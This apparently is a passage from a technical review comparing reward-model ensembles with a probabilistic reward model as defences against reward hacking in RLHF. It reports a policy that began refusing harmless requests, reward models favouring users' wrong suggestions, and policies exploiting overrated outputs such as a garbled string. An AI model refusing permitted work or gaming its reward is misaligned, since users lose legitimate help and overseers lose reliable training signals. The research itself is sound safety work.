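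Zhai and colleagues trained their ensemble with LoRA, which leaves most of a network unchanged and learns a small adjustment. Members with different random starting values were still too similar to estimate uncertainty well, so the researchers stacked the members' adjustment matrices and added a loss term that favors a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. This norm is a practical substitute for the matrix's rank, which is low when the members are copies of one another. The term makes the members' weights differ, but the members may still make the same errors.

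Using unrelated reward models may not be enough either. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models built on three families of base model. Three of the five shared a training pipeline, and the other two each had their own. All five favoured wrong suggestions from users. Whether an ensemble of them would detect these errors depends on how often they erred on the same questions, which the published rates don't show.

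Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, compared ensembles of five reward models with a probabilistic reward model. To simulate conflicting labels, they reversed a growing share of the training preferences. The probabilistic model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the labels increasingly agreed on the reversed preference. The ensembles' uncertainty did not follow this pattern. The probabilistic model was also more uncertain about mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than about ordinary chat, while the ensembles' uncertainty was about the same for all of them.

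They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against each reward model. GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with GPT-4o's:

| Reward | Steps before the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble average | 896 | 47.0% |
| Lowest score in the ensemble | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble average minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Probabilistic model with uncertainty penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

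The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly raised the peak, which fits the finding that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The probabilistic model had the best result by 4.4 points. Its advantage in steps is less meaningful because all the step counts are multiples of 64, so 896 and 960 may be consecutive evaluations.

The policy trained on the ordinary reward model began to refuse harmless requests, while the policy trained with the uncertainty penalty answered them normally. Refusals are common, fluent text, so this is some evidence that an uncertainty penalty can prevent an error that a density penalty would miss.

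The formula behind the probabilistic model's penalty has a weakness, however. Sun and colleagues measure a response's uncertainty by how much its score distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

√( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

Suppose every response in the three-response example has σ = 1 and the recent responses came from the reference model. The ordinary answer's average overlap is 0.99, while the garbled string's is almost zero because its score is far from the others. The garbled string therefore gets the lowest uncertainty of the three. Widening its distribution raises its overlap to about 0.35 at most. With the researchers' penalty weight of 10, the ordinary answer would lose 9.9 points and the garbled string no more than 3.5. The penalty on the string would grow only after the policy had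 begun to write it often. This flaw matters less if overrated responses score only slightly above the rest, as they may have done in the experiments.

Sun and colleagues' training objective combines an uncertainty penalty with a KL penalty, so their comparison doesn't show whether it is better to penalize uncertainty or low density. Dai and colleagues did compare the two approaches, and their support cut-off beat ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds. A more varied ensemble might have done better. Uncertainty penalties can also restrict the policy too much. When Sun and colleagues raised the uncertainty penalty's weight from 10 to 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.
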